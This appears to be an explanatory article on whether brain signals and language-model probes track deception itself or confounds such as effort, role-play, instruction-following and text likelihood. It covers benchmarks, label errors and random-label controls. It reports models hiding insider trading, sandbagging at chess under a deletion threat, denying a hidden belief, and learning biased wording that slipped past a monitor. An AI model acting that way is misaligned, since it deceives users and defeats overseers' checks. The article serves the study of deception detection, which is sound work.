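# How to test whether an internal signal is specific to deception, in brains and in language models

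## What it means for a signal to be specific to deception

An internal signal is specific to deception when it changes with deception itself, not just with things that tend to accompany it. The signal may be a pattern of activity in a human brain or a pattern of numbers inside a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Researchers have found signals of both kinds that separate lies from honest answers, some of them very well, but that alone does not show what the signals measure. People who lie usually want something and have to work a little harder than people who tell the truth, so a signal that tracked only the desire or the effort would also separate lies from honest answers.

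Doubts of this kind are nearly as old as scientific lie detection. *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* (Lee, Niu and colleagues, 2024) notes that when the US National Research Council reviewed the field in 2003, it found scientists still asking many of the questions that critics had put to the lie-detection pioneer William Marston in 1917. Brain scanners and access to the insides of language models have made the measurements much finer, but they can still pick up something other than deception.

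### Falsehood, lie, deception, belief

A falsehood is any false statement, while a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is. Someone who sincerely repeats a mistake utters a falsehood without lying, and a lie can turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes an example from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner is lying, because he believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery and the guards arrest him there.

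The traditional philosophical definition also requires the speaker to address another person and intend that person to believe the statement. Research on language models often leaves out the intention requirement. For instance, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a model as lying when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false.

Deception is any deliberate attempt to give someone a false belief or to keep one in place, not only by lying but also by silence or true statements. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him last night. A signal of the intention to mislead should appear when Mary answers, but a signal that responds only to statements the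 speaker disbelieves would not. Researchers cannot distinguish between these signals with an experiment that uses only outright lies.

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what a human participant has seen on the screen, but researchers have to infer what a language model believes from its behaviour. Cooney and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly when nothing in the prompt encourages a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) put each question to the model five times in its ordinary role as an assistant, and discard the question if the answers disagree with the facts. Researchers dispute whether such checks yield trustworthy labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field lacks the clear cases it needs.

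### From a brain or a model to a score

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the oxygen in blood. When neurons in part of the brain become active, the oxygen level there changes within a second or two, and the scanner can locate the change to within millimetres. The image divides the brain into many small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and has one number for each.

In the classical analysis, participants lie in answer to some questions and tell the truth in answer to others, and researchers subtract the average "truth" image from the average "lie" image. This removes whatever the two conditions share but leaves every difference between them, including differences unrelated to lying. For this reason, Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen (2013), in *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, insist that the conclusions can only be as precise as the match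 between the conditions.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model has a vector for it, often a list of several thousand numbers, that holds the results of the computation so far. These numbers are the model's activations. Anyone who has the model's files can record them exactly, without the noise of a brain scan, as often as they like.

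Voxels and activations can both go into the same formula:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the measurements, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Logistic regression is a common way to find the weights. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts the weights until the probability is high for examples labelled as lies and low for those labelled as honest. With brain images, the result is a neural predictor. With activations, it is a probe, and its weights also define a direction in the model's activation space. The further an activation extends along that direction, the higher the score.

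Logistic regression uses any difference that helps separate the two sets of examples, whether or not that difference has to do with deception. The meaning of the score therefore depends on how the experimenter put the sets together.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes a widely used probe trained on pairs of prompts. One prompt reads "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest person" with "a dishonest person". The researchers follow both prompts with the same true statement, inserted as if the model had written it. They record the activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five, then train a logistic regression to predict, from a single token's activations, which prompt came before the statement.

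Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the last five tokens are left out because a sentence such as "The blue whale is the…" is not yet true or false. The classifier therefore cannot use the truth of the statement and has to use whatever the prompt has changed inside the model.

One strength of this design is that both halves of a pair contain the same statement, so the statement's words cannot reveal which half is which. Oddly, the design also means that the training data contain no lies, since the statement is true in both halves and the model did not choose to make it. The weights capture the difference between two instructions, and researchers hope that the same difference appears when a model actually deceives someone.

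The hope largely held up. On tests that included a model hiding insider trading and a model underperforming on purpose, the probe reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) above 0.96. The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer. A value of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest answers above lies. For comparison, the neural predictor of Lee and colleagues reached 0.566 on single choices, which means it scored a deceptive choice above an honest one about 57 times in 100.

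A detector in use needs a threshold, although the AUROC does not. The probe's users score each answer by averaging its token scores, and they set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary, harmless answers exceed it. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they found that the released code had set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across many answers, instead of from the average score of each answer. At the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers, compared with the original headline figure of at least 96%.

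### Two meanings of "specificity"

Whether a signal is specific to deception depends on what the signal measures. This differs from specificity in medicine and statistics, which is the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. A lie detector that flags 1% of honest answers has a specificity of 99%, but that low false-alarm rate does not show what the detector measures.

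Lee and colleagues illustrate the gap with pregnancy tests, which detect the hormone β-hCG. The tests make very few mistakes in the general population, but certain cancers also raise the hormone, so the tests perform badly in a group that mixes pregnant women with patients who have those cancers. A pregnancy test measures the hormone rather than pregnancy itself, and the two nearly always occur together in the people who usually take the test. Psychologists would say the test lacks discriminant validity, which means not responding to things other than the target.

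Conversely, a signal might track only deception but be so noisy that it often raises false alarms. It would be a poor detector, but finding it would still be scientifically interesting.

A false-alarm rate depends on which honest answers it is measured on. The probe was calibrated to a 1% rate on replies to everyday requests, in which a model has little reason to deceive anyone. We can't infer from that rate how the probe would score an honest answer from a model with a strong incentive to lie.

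### Reasoning backwards from the signal

The step from "this signal appears when people lie" to "this signal appeared, so the person lied" is a case of what neuroscientists call reverse inference. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, found it all over the brain-imaging literature, his own papers included. As a matter of logic it is invalid, since the same brain area may be active for other reasons. It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule states how much. With D for deception and S for the signal:

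P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | not D) × P(not D)]

The left-hand side is the probability of deception given that the signal has appeared. P(D) is the probability of deception before checking for the signal, P(S | D) is how often the signal appears when there is deception, and P(S | not D) is how often it appears when there is none. Experiments on lying tend to focus on P(S | D), but the problem is usually P(S | not D), because "not D" includes every other state a mind or model might be in.

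Poldrack calculated how strongly activity in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language, indicates that a task involves language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, a region there was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). If a task has a 50% chance of involving language, activity in the region raises that probability to only 69%. This multiplies the odds by 2.3, and a factor below 3 is conventionally considered weak evidence.

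Suppose a signal used for lie detection raises an alarm on 90% of lies, 5% of plain honest answers, and 80% of honest answers that people give when they would have gained by lying. The table gives the number of alarms in four test sets.

| Test set | Alarms on lies | Alarms on plain honest answers | Alarms on tempted honest answers | Share of alarms that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lies, 100 plain | 90 | 5 | – | 95% |
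| 100 lies, 900 plain | 90 | 45 | – | 67% |
| 100 lies, 800 plain, 100 tempted | 90 | 40 | 80 | 43% |
| 100 lies, 100 tempted | 90 | – | 80 | 53% |

An experimenter who ran only the test in the top row would report an excellent lie detector. But when the test also includes 800 plain and 100 tempted honest answers, most of the alarms are false. P(D) is now 0.1 and P(S | not D) is 120/900, or about 0.13, so by Bayes' rule P(D | S) is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.12) = 0.43.

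Part of the drop from 95% to 43% occurs because lies have become rarer. That alone would lower the figure to 67%, as the row with 900 plain answers shows. The tempted answers account for the rest of the drop, since they make up a ninth of the honest answers but produce two thirds of the false alarms.

The AUROC would hardly reveal the problem. Counting ties as half, it is 0.93 for the test with 100 plain answers and 0.88 for the test that mixes in honest answers given under temptation. It falls to 0.55 only when every honest answer comes from someone under temptation. Adding thousands more plain answers would make the estimates more precise but would not reveal the weakness. The experimenter has to think of temptation first and then collect honest answers that involve it.

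The signal fires slightly more often on lies (90%) than on honest answers given under temptation (80%). It might respond slightly to deception itself, or the people who lied might just have felt the temptation more strongly.

### The rival explanations

Temptation is one example of a confound, something that varies with deception in an experiment and could explain the signal instead. The literature on brains and language models contains many others.

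In people, a signal that seems to track deception may instead track selfish motive, because most lies serve the liar. Lee and colleagues trained a neural predictor on lies told for money, and it also predicted selfish choices in a game without any lying. The signal may also track mental effort, or the conflict between a true answer that comes to mind first and the false one that has to replace it. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen report that several studies found a network of frontal and parietal areas more active during lying than during truth-telling, while usually no area is more active during truth-telling. Most neuroscientists interpret this as a sign of extra effort. If they are right, a hard but honest answer might activate the same network.

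The classic complaint against the polygraph is that it measures arousal, the bodily excitement that comes with fear or guilt, and an honest suspect who fears that nobody will believe them feels this too. Recognition can also be mistaken for deception, and is easier to overlook. A thief who denies having seen a stolen ring recognises it, but so does the owner who truthfully identifies it. A signal of recognition would therefore distinguish the thief from people who have never seen the ring, but not from the owner.

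In language models, role-play is another possible explanation for a signal that seems to track deception. Researchers often obtain lies by placing a model in a fictional scene, and Smith and colleagues think it unclear whether a model playing a deceiver intends to deceive. A probe might therefore detect role-play rather than deception. Natarajan and colleagues saw signs of this when they retrained the instruction-pair probe on a smaller model and it flagged many harmless passages of fiction. It also flagged an honest answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The model had been told to protect the company's reputation and was asked whether Boeing had known of software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes.

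A closely related possibility is that the signal tracks instruction-following, since many of the lies in these experiments were told on instruction. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely detected the deception that models produced without instruction. A detector that responded to instructions rather than deception would give the same results. But there were few uninstructed cases (271 of 2,979 deceptive responses for the smaller of two models), and they may also differ from the instructed ones in other ways.

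Disobedience can also confound a probe. Von Klinski and colleagues told a model to give its answer in square brackets, then compared a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong sum in square ones. An ideal lie detector would score the correct sum as more honest, but the instruction-pair probe mostly did the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.170. This may be because a model told to play a dishonest person disobeys when it states a true fact, so "dishonest" and "disobedient" overlap in the training pairs. Leaving out the end of each statement should weaken that overlap but may not remove it.

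The signal might reflect wording rather than deception. Lies and honest answers tend to contain different words, and so do the prompts that elicit them. The instruction pairs use the same statement with different prompts, one of which contains the word "dishonest".

The likelihood of the text is a less obvious confound. Because developers train language models to be honest, the models tend to assign higher probabilities to true answers than to false ones. In the main dataset of von Klinski and colleagues, the honest response was more probable than the matching false one in 83% of pairs. A probe that detected only how improbable a sentence was to the model would therefore seem to detect lies fairly well.

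Knowledge of the true answer is the hardest confound to separate from lying, because nobody can state what they believe to be false without having a belief on the matter. If the honest answers in an experiment include guesses and admissions of ignorance, a signal that tracks only knowledge will distinguish them from the lies. A probe that detects whether a statement agrees with what the model takes to be true has a similar problem. It would catch outright lies, which may be enough for some purposes, but it would also fire when a model quotes someone else's error, and it would miss Mary's answer about Valentino, which is true but misleading.

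## What counts as a case of deception, and whether one signal covers the different kinds

A test of specificity needs some examples of deception and some of honesty, and it can be no better than the labels on them. Suppose that a fraction a of the answers labelled as lies are not lies, and a fraction b of the answers labelled as honest are lies. If these mistakes fall at random, a detector whose true AUROC is A will appear to have an AUROC of

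½ + (1 − a − b) × (A − ½)

Wrong labels can greatly lower the score a lie detector can reach. Harm Pressure, a dataset from the benchmark Liars' Bench, gives a language model multiple-choice questions about dangerous science and adds that a correct answer will help the user build a bioweapon. The model counts as lying if it gets a question wrong that it gets right in harmless settings. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect lie detector would score only 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.34 − 0.13), or about 0.77. The checking model probably made some mistakes, so the true ceiling may well be higher.

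Random labeling errors make a good signal look worse than it is. If the errors are systematic, they can also make the wrong signal look best. For example, if most of the "lies" in a dataset are really role-play, a role-play detector will score higher on it than a lie detector.

### Asking neutrally and asking under pressure

Many deception labels for language models come from comparing two answers. The experimenter asks a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, asks it again in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, and checks whether the answers contradict each other.

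*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains about 1,500 examples that test whether a model contradicts its own belief. Each concerns a proposition with one variable part, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt creates a conflict between honesty and some other aim. The benchmark treats the model's reply as its statement, and its answers to three neutral questions about the same proposition as its belief. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check that the belief is stable. A second language model extracts the value that each reply gives to the proposition. The example counts as a lie if the statement and the belief differ. Evasive replies do not count, and neither do cases where the neutral answers are inconsistent, since the model then has no clear belief to contradict.

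Comparing B with the truth gives a separate score for accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so the honesty score does not just measure knowledge. The automatic labels agreed with hand labels in 86.4% of 150 examples. The researchers also took OpenAI's GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked about its earlier answers, and its admissions matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

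Intent is harder to check. MASK's definition of a lie includes the intention to make someone believe the statement. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, but they do not test for the intention in each answer. For one of MASK's six kinds of prompt, they do not check what the model believes either. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) already supplies the facts in these cases. Ren and colleagues assume that the model believes them.

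Liars' Bench also compares answers given with and without pressure, but leaves intent out of its definition. The research group EleutherAI, which entered a 2026 lie-detection contest that used the same definition, objects that the definition counts too much as lying. In one example, a model writes that Ankara is in Turkey, then that it will give a deceptive answer, and then that Ankara is in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench labels this deceptive, although it would hardly mislead anyone.

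Labels can also miss deception. Smith and colleagues describe a MASK example in which a model answers questions on behalf of a church with a rodent infestation. The model admits that the staff know about the rodents, but reassures the questioner with an invented claim that the animals stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the answer honest because it checks only the claim about whether the staff know.

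A detector can separate correctly labeled lies from honest replies without detecting the lying itself. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that the model Gemma 3 27B always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and attached the same reply to all of them, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply is a lie in the first 60 cases and honest in the others. Three other models, acting as judges, told the cases apart with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Since the replies were identical, the judges apparently relied on whether they could answer the question themselves, which is a good guide to what a similar model can answer.

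### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. Of the three, only the poker player is clearly deceiving strategically.

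One observation is often not enough to tell a habit from a strategy. The experimenter has to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes too. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

The same doubt arises about models. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording without any awareness of why. Unless researchers know which, they cannot say whether a deception detector that does not flag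 the summaries has failed.

Role-play also makes labels doubtful. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice as he gave the false assurance that all was well. MASK would label this a lie, but an actor who speaks false lines is not trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to come from real use, the larger and newer models mostly found them much less plausible than a control set of real prompts. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Being asked may have made the models suspicious, so this does not prove that they saw the scenes as fiction while answering.

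Some apparent lies are closer to clumsy attempts to follow instructions. On Harm Pressure, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. The instruction to reply with a single letter seems to have conflicted with the model's tendency to refuse.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the claim once it was told the role-play was over. The plain version seems to have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere. Comparing neutral and pressured answers would still label the claim a lie, because the method relies on the neutral belief persisting under pressure. Asking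 again under pressure does not settle whether the model is lying, since a lying model may repeat the lie.

These ambiguities are worse for chatbots than for animals. We know roughly what a dog wants, and can infer its beliefs from what it does. We are unsure what a chatbot wants or believes, and most of what it does is make more statements.

### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and find each useful but insufficient alone. One is to detect statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its intent. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. They also have to decide whether a model that is knowingly playing a part is asserting anything.

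Another method is to take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes there that it intends to mislead the user, the label is hardly in doubt. But every example labelled deceptive then contains explicit talk of deceiving, and a detector might respond only to that talk. Any deception that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning would also be mislabelled as honest.

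Cooney and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief or pursue a hidden behaviour, and kept only the cases in which the model's reasoning showed it. One model reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine French word forms accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while the instruction-pair probe reached only 0.52. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the judge had an advantage, because the test included only lies that showed in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model secretly believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so these tests can contain only lies that some method can catch.

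Researchers might instead use fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to give a model a known belief or a habit of lying. But this may produce only a reflex, and researchers still have to question the model, much as before, to check whether it holds the belief. Questioning becomes less useful if the training also teaches the model to conceal the belief. Beliefs that affect other behaviour, as in the French example, are easier to verify.

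Models that use tools and carry out tasks can act in ways that contradict what they say, which provides evidence that is unavailable from chatbots. But cases that arise naturally have more possible explanations, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time did not yet deceive strategically in such settings.

The last workaround is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that they might, but object that nobody can check this without good examples of strategic deception, and that an unchecked detector is a poor basis for a costly decision such as halting the use of a model.

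They also suggest testing detectors in games that reward bluffing. If two players are equally skilled and one is given a working detector, that player should win more than half the games. This test doesn't require anyone to label individual statements. But a detector could also help a player win by picking up on features of the game other than deception. In Werewolf, for instance, where some players have secret roles that require lying, it might only learn to recognise the role.

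Other researchers who build lie detectors accept these difficulties but remain optimistic, mainly because they think known falsehoods are a workable target. They argue that experiments can establish whether a model believes many factual statements, and that knowing whether it believes what it has just said would be valuable even without knowing its intent. Another reply is specific to the role-play objection. A human actor has a self to return to and will usually break character if someone is in danger. A language model has learned to imitate many speakers, and its usual assistant persona may be just the most probable of them. If so, there may be no clear difference between a model playing a deceiver and a model deceiving.

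How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will help auditors even if they only respond to something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector of general misbehaviour could fulfil the weak hope without being specific to deception.

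### Detectors that fail on new kinds of lie

If a signal tracks deception in general, a detector fitted to some kinds of lie should work on others. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 200,000 labelled answers from eight families of models, collected in 12 settings. In some settings, a model denied facts on behalf of an employer or agreed with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy). In a chess setting, the prompt threatened the model with deletion if it played too well, and the model underperformed on purpose (sandbagging) by choosing the worse of two moves. In another setting, worked examples marked the right answers with a star. The model then followed a star to a wrong answer and justified its choice without mentioning the star.

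Hopkins and colleagues first labelled candidate lies using signs such as a changed answer. They then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own, 46% changed. The original rule had counted every shift towards a hint as sycophancy, although a hint can tip an unsure model either way at random. The review did not settle whether the models intended to deceive, because GPT-5 was instructed to look for conflict with the evidence and not to infer intent.

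In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the rest. On the types in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 before fine-tuning to 0.95 after. On new types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same model without fine-tuning. More varied training data did not close the gap.

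Whether a detector worked in a new setting depended on how similar that setting looked to the one it was trained on. A detector trained on models that denied an ability involving text characters also worked when models hid their skill at chess. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, and detectors trained on other types of deception almost never caught sandbagging.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. First, a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers. In the star setting, the process that writes the justification may have no information that the star affected the answer, in which case the model would be inventing a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one. Consistent with this, models detected lies better when the question was about another AI's conduct than about their own. Second, some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, as when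 an unsure model gives way to a hint. Third, the setting may have changed what the model believes, so that the detector learns to recognise a change of context.

The first explanation matters less for probes, because they do not need the model to report on itself. The other two concern the labels and would mislead a probe just as easily.

### Sixteen kinds of deception, sixteen probes

Natarajan and colleagues looked for the same problem in probes. They trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts that followed, the layer and the choice of tokens. In an analysis of variance, which divides the differences in performance among their possible sources, the instruction pair accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

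The researchers conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, which the instructions set, rather than the content of the statements. That is possible, but the instructions also set a persona and a tone, and a probe that detected either of those would be just as sensitive to the instructions.

They then wrote an instruction pair for each of 16 kinds of deception in a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table compares the original instruction pair with the best of the 16 for five of the datasets.

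| Dataset | AUROC, original pair | AUROC, best of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (Liars' Bench) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on known facts (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Across all ten datasets, the original probe averaged 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small separate sample, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

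That last figure is inflated, because the researchers chose the probe after seeing the results, and the highest of 16 noisy scores tends to be too high. Two further tests suggest that the result is not all luck. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. So certain probes suit certain datasets, though the reason might be shared wording rather than a shared kind of deception. The researchers also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds, with wording unlike the training instructions. The probe for the matching kind beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with about three expected by chance.

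Natarajan and colleagues found that their probes for some kinds of deception gave very similar scores. The average correlation was 0.85 among the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies. They accept that their probes may partly capture a shared signal of deceptive intent.

### Confounded probes, or several kinds of deception?

These failures of transfer have two main possible explanations. The probes may be tracking a confound present in one dataset but not in the next. Or "deception" may cover several internal processes, in which case a signal could be specific to one and still miss the rest.

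Results below 0.5 favour the first reading. A signal specific to one kind of deception should do no better than guessing on the others, but there is no obvious reason for it to score honest answers above lies. A confound can easily cause this reversal if it is associated with lying in one dataset and with honesty in another. The original probe scored 0.374 on MASK's known facts, and when EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wide range of datasets, each probe significantly reversed its ranking on at least one dataset. Hopkins and colleagues found that transfer followed surface similarity, which also favours the first reading.

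The best evidence for the second reading is that matched probes do better, although their advantage is uneven. Cooney and colleagues add a weaker result from a single probe trained on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instruction pairs. Across 31 models, its median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original. Variety alone did not help, but this comparison did not test whether a probe for one kind of deception works best on that kind. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) divides deception differently from the 16 kinds, separating fabrication from omission and instructed lies from spontaneous ones.

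The two readings can both be partly right. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for truth in several domains, including empirical, logical and ethical statements. The probes transferred well across most domains but failed on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. The researchers conclude that general directions exist alongside specific ones, and that a probe trained on a single domain can miss the general ones. If they are right, two kinds of lie can have something in common even when probes transfer poorly between them. But the combined probe was tested on domains it had trained on, which is easier than handling a new domain, where Hopkins and colleagues' detectors failed.

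Deception may also have no single internal counterpart. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Deception might similarly consist in the way simpler abilities work together, such as modelling what the listener believes, predicting the effect of one's words and pursuing a goal over time. An honest teacher uses all of these too, so a signal that tracked just one of them would appear in many cases of every kind of deception without being specific to deception.

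Both readings predict poor transfer, so testing only on other kinds of lie, such as those in the chess setting, cannot distinguish them. They make different predictions for honest answers that resemble the lies. A signal specific to sycophantic lying should appear when a model endorses a user's mistake but not when it sincerely endorses a user's correct opinion, while a signal of agreement would appear in both cases.

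## Random-label control tasks, selectivity and random-direction baselines

A probe can score well without detecting anything about deception. It has thousands of adjustable weights, which may be enough to memorise each prompt's label. And if two sets of activations differ greatly, many arbitrary directions will separate them. Researchers can check for both problems without new data, by retraining the probe on random labels and by comparing its direction with random directions.

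### How a control task works

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check. Hewitt and Liang trained probes for part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The probes used vectors from ELMo, an early language model whose vector for each word reflects the sentence around it. A probe that assigns the right labels may be using grammatical information in the vector, or it may only be identifying the word and assigning its usual label, since "dog", for example, is nearly always a noun.

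To measure how far recall alone could take a probe, Hewitt and Liang built a control task:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, keeping each label about as common as it really is.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations, using the random labels.
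4. Test both probes on new sentences and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random labels don't follow any grammatical rule, so the new probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. It can do this only for words in its training data, and has to guess the rest. The table shows the results for ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
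|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the two large multilayer probes learn random labels almost as well as the real ones, so their 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder and barely reduced accuracy on the real labels. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right, which matters here because most deception probes are linear.

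Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4) than on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so the probe's extra accuracy there may come from recall.

### Random labels for deception data

In part-of-speech tagging, the word is the recurring item that a probe can memorise. In deception data, examples usually share a question, prompt or scenario instead. The experimenter can randomise the labels with or without regard to which examples share one, and this choice determines what the control can detect.

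The simplest control shuffles all the labels, regardless of group. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a probe that sorts activations into three classes. The probe's accuracy had ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across models, and it fell to an average of 0.332, close to the 0.333 expected from guessing. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels and keeps the real test labels, which also checks that success depends on the link between labels and activations.

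The score has to come from examples the probe did not train on. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that logistic regression could perfectly separate the training examples for all 148 concepts tested, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were examples. In that situation, a probe can usually fit random labels perfectly too.

A full shuffle is a good test for mistakes such as test answers leaking into the training set, but it is almost useless for detecting confounds. Suppose a dataset has 100 answers from an insider-trading scenario, of which 90 are lies, and 100 from a trivia quiz, of which 10 are lies. A probe that recognises only the scenario has an AUROC of 0.90. (If we pair a random lie with a random honest answer, 81% of the time the lie comes from the trading scenario and the honest answer from the quiz. Another 18% of the time both come from the same scenario, which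 counts as half.) After a full shuffle, the retrained probe would score about 0.50. The original probe would therefore have a high selectivity of 0.40, even though it cannot distinguish lies from honest answers within either scenario.

The experimenter can instead shuffle the labels only within each scenario. The trading scenario still has 90 answers labelled as lies and the quiz still has 10, but these labels are assigned at random. A probe that detects only the scenario still scores about 0.90 on the shuffled labels, so its selectivity falls to zero. To score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, a probe must also separate lies from honest answers within a scenario.

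Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used a control of this kind in a study of mathematical and other reasoning. They let a model reason in writing, then copied its activations at one token into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise, then trained a probe to predict this label from the activations alone. But activations from early in the reasoning were labelled "recovering" more often than later ones, so the probe might only have been detecting the token's position in the reasoning.

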